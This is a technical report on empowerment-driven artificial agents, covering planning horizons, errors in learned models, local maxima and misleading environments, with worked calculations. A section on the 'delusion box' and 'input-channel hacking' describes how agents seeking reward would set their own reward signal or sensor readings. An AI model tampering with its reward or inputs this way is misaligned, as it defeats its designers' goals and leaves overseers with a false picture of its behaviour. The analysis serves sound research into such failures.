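Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment tracks an agent's survival better than its energy level does. Switching off a robot reduces its empowerment to zero, even if its battery is full. For the hungry agent, though, energy level is the better indicator. With 6 units left and food 8 steps away, it is certain to die, but its five-step empowerment is as high as ever.

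They also argue that empowerment lets an agent tell whether it is drifting towards death or away from it. In their example, an agent on a narrow, windy bridge can recognise that a gust is more likely to blow it off from the edge than from the middle. The argument works for gusts because one can strike at the next step, but it works for hunger only if the planning horizon reaches as far as the food.

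The paper makes a conceptual argument and relies on simulations by Guckelsberger and Polani (2014) for evidence that empowerment can keep agents alive when energy is scarce. In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, several agents shared an environment with limited resources, and their strategies were consistent with those of rational individuals who had a utility function designed for the purpose. Such scarcity is compatible with the condition above, because a scarce resource can still be close enough to fall within the planning horizon.

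### What a longer horizon costs

A longer horizon is the obvious remedy, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with its length. Four actions give 1,024 sequences over 5 steps and about 1.1 trillion over 20. At a million sequences per second, a computer would take about a millisecond to check every sequence for 5 steps and almost 13 days for 20 (own calculations). A greedy agent has to repeat the calculation for every next state it considers.

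Counting reachable states instead of sequences avoids most of this work, since an agent on an open grid can reach only 841 cells in 20 steps. However, this shortcut works only in a world without noise.

Another way to save time is to calculate in longer blocks. If the agent holds each action for four steps, 1,024 sequences cover 20 steps. But the calculation then leaves out every place that the agent can reach only by changing direction within a four-step block.

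In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv call relying on a strict horizon "problematic" in most scenarios, including games. One of their remedies is "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends them. If an agent keeps 16 five-step sequences at every stage, it can look 20 steps ahead by checking about 4.5 million sequences instead of 1.1 trillion (own calculation). This helps only if the agent keeps the one sequence that leads towards the food. According to Salge and colleagues, a little noise helps because the method then prefers sequences whose outcomes lie far apart.

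Their other remedy is a "soft horizon". The agent roughly predicts what it could do after each sequence, and prefers sequences that should preserve its future options. It also groups sequences into strategies according to how much their possible futures overlap. Anthony and colleagues report that this performs quite well in a box-pushing world based on Sokoban and in a predator game based on Pac-Man, though they did not set out to beat the best game-playing programs. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* also applies the soft horizon to the Gambler's Problem, a textbook problem in which a player bets on coin flips until reaching a target sum or going broke. This problem is closer to a slow death, since a bet can leave the player solvent now but short of money later.

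A longer horizon can also make different states look alike. In the 10 × 10 maze from the early experiments, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can prefer some cells to others. With a horizon of 100 steps, it can reach every cell from every other cell, so empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

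In a noisy world, looking further ahead can lower an open-loop estimate of empowerment, as it did in the "dangerous" grid of Gregor and colleagues. Suppose the wind has a 10% chance of pushing the agent off course at each step, and any push makes a fixed sequence of actions miss the food. The sequence then succeeds 43% of the time if the food is 8 steps away and 12% of the time if it is 20 steps away. If eating and starving are the only outcomes, the agent's empowerment is 0.27 bits in the first case and 0.07 bits in the second (own calculations). The distant food is within the horizon but adds little to the empowerment estimate, even if an agent that reacts to the wind could reach it.

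Tiomkin and colleagues use a linear approximation to avoid the exponential growth in computation in continuous worlds. It assumes that the agent's actions are weak, so it considers only small changes to the path the system would take if the agent did nothing. This works for a pendulum but not for the hungry agent. Over a horizon of 25 steps, doing nothing leads to death, and so does a tiny change to that path. The approximation would therefore give zero empowerment everywhere except very close to the food, although an exact calculation would find the sequences that reach it. The agent could foresee its death but would still have no direction to go in.

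### Adding up future empowerment

An agent can also keep the short horizon and add up the empowerment of all the states it expects to pass through:

V = E(s₀) + δE(s₁) + δ²E(s₂) + …

Here δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later states less weight. By dying, the agent now loses all the empowerment it would have had afterwards. With δ = 0.9 and a five-step horizon, the hungry agent's total is 47.1 bits if it stays put until it starves, and 59.3 bits if it walks to the food and remains there. It therefore has a reason to go while it still has all 20 units.

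A smaller δ weakens the warning. With δ = 0.5, the difference between eating and starving is less than 0.001 bits at 20 units, so a small error in the estimates could hide it. At 8 units, the agent's last chance, the difference is 0.57 bits (own calculations).

The sum works because the agent does ordinary long-term planning with empowerment as its reward. It needs a model that predicts starvation many steps ahead and an empowerment value for every state it might visit. The computation grows with the number of states instead of the number of long sequences, because the agent can reuse each state's value.

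Leibfried and colleagues published a related method in 2019. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, describe it as trading off reward and empowerment using a Bellman-like principle, in which the value of a state depends on the value of the states that follow. The method improved the early performance of simulated ant and humanoid robots. This is evidence that combining reward with empowerment helps with learning, but it doesn't show whether the method prevents slow deaths.

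### Giving the agent a goal

Catenacci Volpi and Polani doubt that empowerment can express everything an organism must do to survive, and think some needs require explicit goals. Their method calculates empowerment over only those ways of choosing action sequences that keep the agent's expected return on a task above a chosen threshold. The expected return is the total reward the agent can expect from a sequence and everything that follows it, so it can cover events far beyond the horizon.

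A stricter version of this rule, which counts only five-step sequences after which the agent could still reach the food, would help the hungry agent. With 20 units, all 61 cells remain available and the value is 5.93 bits. The value starts to fall at 17 units, when the agent could no longer walk five steps directly away from the food and still get back. At 12 units, 13 cells remain and the value is 3.70 bits. At 8 units, only the cell five steps closer to the food remains, and the value is 0 (own calculations). The agent is therefore warned while it can still reach the food, and it has a reason to move towards the food because doing so leaves more cells available than moving away.

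This method requires someone to define the task, and the agent must work out the expected returns before it can calculate its empowerment. Catenacci Volpi and Polani do this for grid worlds in which the agent can observe the full state. The knowledge that keeps the agent alive comes from the task, and empowerment measures how much freedom the agent has left while it does the task.

*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) also combines empowerment with bodily needs. It argues that control over future states makes an agent more likely to meet its later needs. If a need becomes urgent only after many steps, the agent gets this benefit only if it estimates its control far enough ahead.

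### Why short horizons often work anyway

Short horizons have produced sensible behaviour in many simulations, and researchers have some evidence of why. Klyubin and colleagues had found a link between high empowerment and a central position in their maze. In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested whether this link also holds in a box-pushing world and in random networks, by comparing empowerment with closeness centrality, a measure of how near a state is to all the others. They concluded that the local structure of these worlds contained information about their global structure.

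The relationship broke down in the box-pushing world when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Salge and colleagues suggest that the relationship may require a world with similar rules throughout, so that what the agent can do nearby is a good guide to what it could do elsewhere. They admit that "no full or even partial characterization" of the cases where it holds is known. Guckelsberger and Salge make the stronger claim that an agent that improves its empowerment locally is likely to improve it globally.

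Hunger in the example breaks the rule that nearby conditions predict distant ones, because the agent's energy has no effect until it runs out and the agent dies. A real animal usually weakens as it starves, so its present abilities partly indicate its future. This helps if it can find food nearby, but food beyond its planning horizon still doesn't raise its empowerment value.

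## How do errors in a learned model create control that does not exist?

The hungry agent starves even though its model of the world is correct. An agent that has to learn its model can also be wrong about what its actions do, even if it calculates empowerment perfectly. It may miss control it has or detect control that doesn't exist. The second error is more serious for an empowerment drive, because the drive moves the agent towards the states with the highest estimated empowerment.

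### False outcomes and missing noise

A learned model can make an agent appear to have control it lacks by predicting different outcomes for actions that have the same effect. This can also happen when the model predicts the average outcome of each action correctly but underestimates the noise around it.

A single false prediction can greatly inflate an agent's calculated empowerment. Suppose that all of an agent's 100 actions lead to the same state, but its model predicts that one of them leads somewhere else. The calculated empowerment is then 1 bit instead of 0, because the action probabilities that maximize it give half the weight to the mispredicted action. If the model is wrong about seven actions and predicts a different false outcome for each, the estimate is 3 bits (own calculations).

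For a one-dimensional Gaussian channel, empowerment is E = ½ log₂ (1 + signal/noise), so a model that understates the noise overestimates empowerment. The table gives the estimates when the signal (the variance that the agent's actions produce in the outcome) and the true noise are both 1 (own calculations).

| Noise in the model | Calculated empowerment | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 bits | −0.49 bits |
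| 10 | 0.07 bits | −0.43 bits |
| 1 (correct) | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 1.73 bits | +1.23 bits |
| 0.01 | 3.33 bits | +2.83 bits |

Overestimating the noise can lower the empowerment estimate by at most 0.5 bits, the agent's true empowerment, while underestimating it can raise the estimate by any amount. If a model is equally likely to make the noise ten times too high or ten times too low, the average estimate is 0.90 bits, almost twice the true value (own calculation).

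Understating the noise by the same factor everywhere often does little harm, because it raises all the estimates by similar amounts. But if the noise is extremely understated, every state scores close to the maximum, so Jung and colleagues had to add artificial noise to their simulators. They set its level for each task by trial and error, because too much noise makes the outcomes hard to tell apart.

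### Where the noise goes missing

An error that varies from place to place is worse than a uniform one, and scarce data can cause it. Suppose an agent has visited each place twice and estimates the noise variance there from the difference between the two results. In about one place in nine, the results will happen to be so close that the estimate is less than a hundredth of the true variance. A place with 0.5 bits of empowerment will then appear to have more than 3.33 bits (own calculation).

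Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by using Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a value together with its uncertainty, which normally grows with distance from the data. They trained a separate one for each combination of action and state variable, using the transitions the agent had experienced.

When Jung and colleagues' method predicts several steps ahead, it feeds the mean of each prediction into the next and discards the uncertainty, so the final variance includes only the noise from the last step. They acknowledge that this tends to underestimate the variance, but they consider the error negligible over their horizons of three to five steps.

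Whether it is negligible depends on the system. In the table below, the noise is assumed to have a variance of 1 at every step, and the agent's actions a combined power of 1. The system amplifies or dampens actions and noise equally, so the true empowerment is 0.5 bits in every case (own calculations).

| What happens to a deviation at each step | Estimate over 3 steps | Estimate over 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
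| It halves | 0.60 bits | 0.61 bits |
| It stays the same | 1.00 bit | 1.29 bits |
| It doubles | 2.23 bits | 4.21 bits |

An agent using these estimates would prefer unstable states, even though it has no more control there than in stable ones. A pendulum is a poor test for this error because its upright position is unstable but also has the highest true empowerment, so the error would push the agent toward the correct state.

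### The highest estimate is usually too high

Estimation errors matter even if they average zero. Suppose an agent compares 100 states that all have exactly 2 bits of empowerment, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The highest estimate will average about 2.75 bits. If one of the 100 states actually has 2.5 bits, the agent will rank it highest only about 22% of the time (own calculations).

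Choosing the highest estimate also favours the states that the agent knows least about. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits for half of the 100 states and 0.5 bits for the other half, the highest estimate will almost always come from the second half and average about 3.1 bits (own calculation). An empowerment drive can therefore lead an agent to where its model is worst, as prediction-error curiosity does, even though the empowerment formula subtracts noise.

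A greedy agent compares only a few next states at a time. If it compares five, the highest estimate would average 2.35 bits instead of 2.75. But the agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it can reach many overestimated states over a long run.

In a bicycle experiment by Jung and colleagues, estimation errors changed what an agent did. A simulated rider with exact knowledge of the physics used empowerment to keep a bicycle upright. When the bicycle started upright but tipping at 20 degrees per second, the rider recovered in one direction and fell in the other, although the two cases should be mirror images. Jung and colleagues traced the difference to random errors in the empowerment estimates, and with more samples the bicycle stayed up in both cases. They note that both starting points were close to the limit of what any rider could recover from.

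More samples fixed the problem in the bicycle example because the errors came from sampling. If the model itself is wrong, drawing more samples from it only gives a more precise estimate of the same false value.

### Options that the agent never tries

An agent can correct its model by acting and observing what happens. An empowerment drive makes this less likely, because the agent never carries out the full action sequences it uses to probe its options. It can stay indefinitely next to an option that exists only in its model and never test it.

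Suppose someone has painted a door on a wall, and the agent's model predicts that it opens because other doors did. The agent can actually reach 30 cells from the spot in front of it. The model adds a cupboard of five cells behind the door, which raises the empowerment estimate from 4.91 to 5.13 bits (own calculation). The model also predicts little room to move inside the cupboard, so a greedy agent has no reason to try the door and stays in front of it. If the model had predicted a large hall instead, the agent would have tried the door and found that it does not open.

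The imaginary options most likely to survive are therefore those that add to the agent's choices but lead somewhere it doesn't want to go. A false prediction of death is an extreme case. If two buttons do nothing, but the model predicts that one is fatal, the agent's estimated empowerment is 1 bit. A greedy agent will never press the supposedly fatal button, so it will never learn that it has no control.

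Gregor and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent carry out its options, so the guessing network scores them by where the agent actually ended up. An option for going through the painted door would end in front of the wall, as would an option for walking up to it. If the agent has 30 equally likely options and these two always end in the same place, the network can do no better than give each a probability of one half. Both options then get 3.9 bits instead of the maximum of 4.9 (own calculation).

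Gregor and colleagues argue that an option is useless to an agent that cannot learn to carry it out, even if it is possible in theory. The 2026 method of Ji and colleagues follows a similar principle, since it runs a skill from each chosen state to find out what the agent can do there. The disadvantage is that the agent has to act before it can learn, so it must fall into a trap before the result can affect its reward. An agent with a good model could have foreseen the trap.

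### Energy from overlapping bodies

The rules of a simulator can create strange sources of control even without any learning, as in the collision experiment in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*. Each of the two round agents has a radius of 0.15 metres, so they touch when their centres are 0.3 metres apart. The simulation lets them overlap and then pushes them apart, using a constant that sets how hard the collision is.

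As a result, the test agent's empowerment was higher where the bodies overlapped at the start. The researchers compare the overlap to potential energy, like that of a cyclist at the top of a hill. The agent can partly steer the extra speed that the push gives it.

The agent calculated its empowerment with the same simulator in which it moved, so this control was real within the simulation. The experiment didn't test the simulator as a model for robots with hard bodies, but the control would be imaginary in that case. The calculation would assign high values to positions that no robot could occupy, and a drive based on those values could push a robot against its neighbour.

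The paper also suggests using false models on purpose. A designer who wants a robot to avoid all collisions could alter its model to predict that the robot will break down after hitting something. The robot would then stay clear of obstacles even if contact did no harm. This works because the drive responds to the model whether or not the model is true, which is also why accidental errors mislead the agent.

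### What the variational bound guarantees

A variational bound is a lower limit on the agent's real empowerment only if the outcomes come from the real environment. It protects against a poor guessing network, which can only lower the estimate, but not against errors in a learned model that supplies the outcomes.

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, draw the outcomes from a model of the environment's dynamics. The bound then guarantees only that

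estimated empowerment ≤ empowerment in the model

Empowerment can be higher in the learned model than in the real environment, so the estimate can be too high. Karl and colleagues state that their method assumes a high-quality model. A better guessing network cannot compensate for a bad model, because it only brings the estimate closer to the model's false value for empowerment.

For example, suppose that two buttons both turn a lamp on, but the model predicts that the second turns it off. A network trained on the model's predictions learns to infer the first button from a lit lamp and the second from a dark one. If the buttons are equally likely and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the bound is 0.99 bits, although the agent has no control over the lamp. In the real environment, the lamp is always lit, so the network always guesses the first button, and the bound calculated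 from real outcomes is −2.33 bits (own calculations). This is a valid lower limit on the true value of 0, and a score this low would show that something was wrong.

Karl and colleagues also improve the agent's policy by following the slope of the estimate through the model. This makes learning efficient, but it can lead the policy to a false peak as easily as to a real one. After training, the agent follows the finished policy without calculating empowerment. A separate network tracks the agent's current state from new observations, which corrects mistakes about where the agent is but not about what its actions do.

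### Three learned estimates and their tests

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) presents a different method for learning empowerment, called Latent-GCE. It learns a matrix that converts a sequence of actions into a predicted final state, then calculates empowerment with the standard formula for the capacity of a Gaussian channel. For images, it first learns to compress observations and action sequences into short codes in which this relationship is approximately linear.

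| Method | What it learns | How noise enters the estimate | Tests with learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | A Gaussian process for each action and state variable | Predicted variance of the last step | Pendulum |
| Karl and colleagues | A neural network model of the dynamics and a guessing network | Noise in the learned dynamics | Balls in a box, two-legged robot |
| Zhao and colleagues | A matrix for each state that links actions to outcomes | Same assumed level everywhere | Ball in a box, pendulum, mountain car, cart with a pole, hopping robot |

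In the test by Jung and colleagues, the agent started with no knowledge of the pendulum and updated its model every 10 steps. It reached the upright region after about 250 steps and behaved stably after three 500-step episodes. The researchers compared the agent with RMAX, an algorithm that was given an explicit goal and systematically explored unvisited places. RMAX needed 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but ultimately performed somewhat better on the goal.

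Much of this difference comes from the models. RMAX used a grid and had to visit nearly every cell, while the Gaussian processes could generalise from a few examples because the pendulum moves smoothly. The learned model was accurate enough for an empowerment drive to work, but the pendulum has only two state variables.

Karl and colleagues used exact dynamics for their pendulum and learned the dynamics in their other tests. A single ball learned to avoid the walls of its box, where part of its movement would have no effect. Four balls with laser distance sensors also avoided the walls but moved closer to one another, because their movements changed the sensor readings more at short range. A simulated robot with 24 sensor readings learned to balance on two legs.

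These behaviours make sense, but they don't show that the empowerment values are correct. With the four balls, a model that exaggerated the effect of nearby movements could have produced the same attraction. Comparing the estimates with values calculated from the true simulator would show whether they were exaggerated.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method, Latent-GCE, with that of Karl and colleagues and with VIM, the open-loop variational method that Mohamed and Rezende published in 2015. All three succeeded with a ball in a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently stabilised the pendulum. Its average estimates also varied less across 10 training runs. When the agent saw the pendulum only through 64 × 64 pixel images, Latent-GCE learned to swing it up and balance it, while VIM failed to give the upright position a high value. Latent-GCE also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing,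 with a 64-step horizon.

The learned values were also good enough to affect a choice of route. Zhao and colleagues placed an agent in a box with two tunnels to a goal. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, the agent took the shorter, narrower tunnel. As they gave more weight to learned empowerment, it increasingly preferred the longer, wider one.

The comparison with "true" empowerment is weaker evidence than it looks. For the pendulum, Zhao and colleagues calculated the reference values from a linear approximation with added Gaussian noise, the same kind of channel their method assumes. They also normalised the maps before comparing them, so overstating every value by the same factor would not have changed the result. Low variation between training runs is useful, but several runs can produce the same wrong value.

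A more specific weakness is that Latent-GCE assumes the same noise level in every state. It learns its matrix by minimising the average squared error of its predictions, but its capacity formula does not include the error that remains after training. A calm state and a windy state therefore score the same if the agent's actions have the same average effects in both. For instance, if the action power is 3 and the noise variance is 1 in the calm state and 16 in the windy one, both score 1 bit, although the true value in the windy state is 0.12 bits (own calculation). The standard simulators for the pendulum, the cart and the hopping robot have no wind or other random disturbances, so these tests could not expose the weakness.

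Latent-GCE learns from action sequences that the agent has carried out, which makes it less likely to count options that don't exist. This protection weakens as the agent settles into a routine. In the pendulum test, the empowerment values took about 200,000 steps to stabilize, and the policy took about 800,000 more. An agent that balances well rarely tries anything else, so its estimate of what else it could do depends increasingly on old data and extrapolation.

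Jung and colleagues, Karl and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues did not directly measure how often empowerment agents exploit model errors. A direct test could add a known false option, such as the painted door, to a model and record how often the agent goes there and how long it takes to notice the error. The worked examples above show that the error can happen, and the successful experiments show that it doesn't always ruin behaviour, but neither shows how common it is.

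### New places that look worse than they are

Learning can also make an estimate too low. Gregor and colleagues' agent avoided unfamiliar areas for this reason, because its guessing network had not been trained there. With 30 equally likely options, a pure guess gives the correct option a probability of 1/30, and the reward is 0 bits. If the network is confidently wrong and gives the correct option a probability of 0.001, the reward is −5.1 bits. In a familiar place, where that probability is 0.9, the reward is 4.8 bits (own calculations).

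The bound remains valid here because an underestimate is still a lower bound. According to Gregor and colleagues, the agent needs an estimate of how much control it will have after learning, and a bound based on its current abilities cannot provide that.

The method used in the digit and distractor tests reduces this problem. Its guessing network reconstructs actions, and because even random actions lead to different places, the network can learn from them before the agent can act on purpose. The method also includes exploratory runs in which only the guessing network learns, so an early bad guess doesn't make the agent less likely to return.

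In another experiment with this method, early estimates of empowerment were too low because the agent had not yet learned to use the control available to it. The agent could push up to three blocks around a 6 × 6 grid, using 15 actions at a time. It first learned to reach different places and only later to control the blocks, although they had been movable all along. With three blocks, its estimated empowerment eventually reached 7.1 nats, equivalent to about 1,200 distinct states.

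Jung and colleagues deal with unfamiliar places by raising their scores:

adjusted score = E + w (log N − E)

E is the estimated empowerment, N is the number of probing sequences, and w runs from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain. With 125 sequences, the maximum empowerment is about 7 bits, so a state with an estimate of 2 bits and a w of 0.5 scores about 4.5 bits (own calculation). The bonus overstates the agent's control by design. The agent goes to the uncertain state and collects data there, and the bonus shrinks as the predictions improve.

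A penalty for uncertainty, instead of a bonus, would keep the agent away from states whose high scores may be errors, but it would also stop the agent from correcting scores that are too low. The bonus has a different flaw. Because w depends only on the uncertainty of the next step, the bonus doesn't lead the agent to test a false option several steps away if the next step is already familiar.

Averaging several models is another possible safeguard. In the example with 100 equal states, averaging five models with independent errors would lower the highest estimate from about 2.75 to 2.34 bits. But models trained on the same limited data are likely to share some errors. If half of the error variance is common to all five models, the highest estimate falls only to 2.58 bits (own calculations).

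Both safeguards also depend on the models being uncertain where they are wrong. Jung and colleagues describe a case where a model would be wrong but confident. RMAX had to learn a cost that is the same everywhere except in a small region around the goal. They expected a Gaussian process trained on the agent's early experience to predict the same cost everywhere with very high confidence, and the agent to miss the goal for a long time. They used a grid for RMAX instead.

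## Can an environment mislead an agent that measures its control correctly?

An agent with a perfect model can calculate every empowerment value correctly and still settle in the wrong place by following those values.

### Staying in the small room

Catenacci Volpi and Polani note that greedy steps eventually take an agent to a local maximum, a state that scores higher than all its neighbours. A better state may exist further away.

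Suppose a room of 5 × 5 cells opens onto a corridor, one cell wide and 12 cells long, that leads to a large hall. With a horizon of 5, the best cell in the room has 4.86 bits of empowerment and the hall has 5.93. In the middle of the corridor, the agent can reach only 11 cells, which gives 3.46 bits. An agent that starts in the room will therefore stay there. Closed-loop probing removed the dip in empowerment on the windy bridge, but it can't remove the dip in the corridor, because the corridor really does restrict what the agent can do next. Adding up future empowerment helps only if later states have enough weight. The agent still stays in the room with a discount factor of 0.9, but leaves for the hall with 0.99 (own calculations).

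A local maximum can also stop an agent from using an option that attracted it. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi in a 5 × 5 grid, a standard test problem in which the taxi takes a passenger from one marked cell to another. The values ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats. A waiting passenger raised the empowerment of the passenger's cell and of cells up to two steps away, because picking the passenger up gives the taxi another way to affect the world. Jung and colleagues point out that such places are also subgoals of the delivery task, and expected a greedy agent to find them much faster than random exploration would.

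A taxi that finds the passenger may still not deliver them. Take a simplified version with no random moves or inner walls, where the taxi is in a corner with a waiting passenger. In three steps it can reach ten cells with the passenger still waiting, or six cells with the passenger on board, which gives 16 outcomes, or 4 bits of empowerment. Once the passenger is on board, the taxi can't let them out before the destination. If the destination is more than two moves away, only ten outcomes remain, or 3.32 bits (own calculations). A taxi that greedily maximizes empowerment would therefore never pick the passenger up, because doing so removes the option that made its empowerment higher there.

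### Control over one's own sensors

Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can sense, so a device that lets the agent set its own sensor readings can score very highly. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), described such a device and named it the "delusion box". It sits between the world and the agent's sensors:

oₜ = d(aₜ, oₜᵉ)

Here oₜᵉ is the reading the world would have produced, aₜ is the agent's action, and oₜ is the reading the agent receives. The agent chooses the program d as part of its action. At first the box passes every reading on unchanged.

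Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of idealised agent and argued that three of them would use the box:

- An agent that seeks reward would set its reward signal to the maximum. It would start no later than when it gave the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. If r̄ is half the maximum, the threshold is two thirds (own calculation).
- An agent that seeks a goal would produce the observations that count as success.
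- An agent that seeks correct predictions would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, because the box hides the part of the world it has yet to learn about.

Empowerment is not one of the four drives, but the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which otherwise defends empowerment as an aim for AI systems, makes a similar argument about it, which it calls "input-channel hacking". In a text world, a command that echoes whatever is typed would give the agent nearly the maximum empowerment. In a three-dimensional world, a mirror would also score highly, because each movement the agent makes produces a different image.

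The standard limits on information explain why such devices are hard to beat. If a sensor has M possible readings, then

I(A; S′) ≤ H(S′) ≤ log₂ M

If the agent has enough different action sequences, a box that lets it choose any reading reaches this limit, so no other state can score higher.

On the endless grid, the agent's 3,125 five-step sequences lead to only 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Suppose the grid contains a terminal that displays the agent's last five commands instead of carrying them out. An agent at the terminal can't move, but it can produce 3,125 different displays, so its empowerment is 11.61 bits (own calculations).

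Massari and colleagues reason that an agent must have some control over its environment to control its future sensor readings. This remains true at the terminal, which is part of the environment, but the part the agent controls can be as small as one screen.

An empowerment drive also differs from the three drives that Ring and Orseau expected to use the box, because it doesn't require the agent to deceive itself. A reward-seeking agent gains only when it changes its reward signal, but an empowerment agent gets the full score from being able to change its readings, so it could stand beside the box forever without switching it on. Its picture of the world would stay accurate, and an observer would notice only that it never left.

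If the agent used the box to its full capacity, H(S′|A) would be zero, and its readings would contain only what it had put there. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* proves that an agent's empowerment can be in tension with its plasticity, the influence of its observations on its actions. The box is an extreme case (the application is this report's own), because the outside world cannot change what an agent does if the agent writes all its own readings.

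### Control that is worth nothing

An agent can have real control that is useless to it. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of an effective number of successor states, with no term for how good those states are. If one choice decides whether the agent eats and another decides whether a lamp is red or green, each provides 1 bit. Swapping the labels on the outcomes doesn't change the mutual information, so calculating it more accurately doesn't distinguish the choice that controls food from the one that controls the lamp.

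A panel on which the agent can set any of 64 lamp patterns gives it 6 bits of empowerment, while a store where it can take one of four foods gives it 2 bits (own calculation). A greedy agent would choose the panel, just as it would choose a television whose channels it can select. Food scores more only if eating gives the agent further options within its horizon.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes video games as "empowerment superstimuli" and offers this as evidence that people seek empowerment. Games are also a plausible example of how an environment can mislead an agent that measures its control correctly. A player has a great deal of control over what happens on the screen, but using it need not improve anything outside the game.

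### A controller that pushes the agent off the track

Unlike the environments discussed so far, the one in Tiomkin and colleagues' Race experiment is partly hostile to the agent. It uses the same movement rules as their hallway. The ready-made controller, which they call an oracle, normally steers the agent round a circular track, but in a few states it pushes the agent off the track into a death state. Noise can also throw the agent into fatal obstacles.

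As in the hallway, the agent sometimes follows its empowerment drive instead of the oracle's advice. The test is whether the drive can keep the agent alive despite that bad advice.

| Probing | No noise | Noise level 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Copes with the track | Almost completely fails |
| Closed-loop (process empowerment) | Copes with the track | Still copes |

Tiomkin and colleagues describe these results and show drawn paths, but they don't give survival rates. They describe a clear contrast at a noise level of 0.25, but its size is unknown. Some paths also stop partway round the track, at local maxima where no neighbouring state has higher empowerment, so the agent avoids a crash but makes no further progress.

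The oracle is also a weak opponent. It gives the same push every time the agent is in the same state, and the transition probabilities include those pushes, so an agent with a correct model can predict them. The oracle doesn't learn about the agent or adapt to it. Tiomkin and colleagues describe the set-up as a simplified version of a multi-agent world and leave the full version to future work. They expect closed-loop probing to matter even more there, because two interacting agents would react to each other at every step.

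### An opponent that waits

A patient opponent could defeat either kind of probing. This is an argument from the definition, and the Race experiment doesn't test it.

Empowerment doesn't reflect dangers beyond the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent calculates. Tiomkin and colleagues count this limit as an advantage, since the agent only has to calculate values near its path. But an opponent who knows the horizon can offer the agent many harmless choices within it and set a trap beyond it.

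Suppose a hunter builds a row of rooms with lamp panels that provide 2 bits in the first room, 3 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. The first door locks behind the agent, and twenty steps later the hunter kills it. With a horizon of 5, the agent's empowerment can't reflect its coming death until 15 steps after the door locks (own calculation). Until then, each room does give the agent more control over its next few observations than the last.

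A long enough horizon can solve the problem of hunger because food stays where it is, but the hunter can respond to a longer horizon by waiting longer. The bait is also easy to make, because lamps score as high on empowerment as anything the agent needs.

Closed-loop probing can't help once the agent has no way out. Measuring control by carrying out options, as Gregor and colleagues do, wouldn't help either, because the hunter could let every trial succeed. An agent that adds up future empowerment could avoid the first room, but only if its model includes the hunter's plan and the agent gives enough weight to later losses.

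### What the remedies need to know

One way to deal with the delusion box is to measure the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its sensor readings. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* calls this the most obvious solution. Tiomkin and colleagues mention the same choice in a footnote but treat it as irrelevant to their work, because in many applications the sensors show the whole relevant state. That assumption fails when a delusion box sits between the world and the sensors.

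The agent then needs a model of what produces its readings. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a general version of this remedy, defining an agent's utility on its model of the environment. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward signal directly.) The paper accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

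An accurate model does not fully solve the problem, because the delusion box is part of the world too. The terminal's memory is physical, and the agent really does control its contents. Someone still has to decide which parts of the world count towards empowerment. The table shows how that decision changes the empowerment at the food store, the lamp panel and the terminal (own calculations). In the last row, the terminal can also set the agent's food gauge, which has 16 possible readings.

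| What counts as the outcome | Food store | Lamp panel | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensor readings | 2 bits | 6 bits | 11.6 bits |
| The full state of the world, including the terminal's memory | 2 bits | 6 bits | 11.6 bits |
| The actual food supply | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The reading on the food gauge | 2 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The agent goes to the food only in the third row. That row requires the designer to know that food matters and to have a measure of food that the agent can't falsify.

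A designer can make the same decision in practice by choosing the agent's sensors carefully. In the early grid world with a pushable box, empowerment rose near the box only if the agent could sense it. Salge and colleagues add that sensing makes no difference if the box is fixed. The choice of sensors can therefore add or remove an attraction without changing the world. Leaving out the lamps would stop the agent from wasting time on the panel, but it wouldn't protect the remaining sensors from tampering.

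Measuring influence on the world's state can also overestimate what the agent is able to do. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that the calculation treats the agent as a box outside the world that can always send any sequence of outputs, but someone could unplug the wire that carries them. Some sequences are also impossible for the agent to find. For example, certain strings of characters would give anyone who typed them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive calculation would treat that money as within reach. The essay suggests counting only states that the agent could feasibly reach, which would require a realistic model of the agent's computing power.

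The remaining option is to give the agent a task. In Catenacci Volpi and Polani's method, a weight μ sets how much the expected return on the task counts relative to empowerment. They tested it with four-step empowerment in a 12 × 12 grid where the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel. With μ = 0.03, the agent stopped at the tunnel's entrance. With μ = 0.04, it stopped one cell inside, and with μ = 0.17, it reached the goal from every cell. Adding a task can therefore get an agent out of a local maximum, but only if the task has enough weight.

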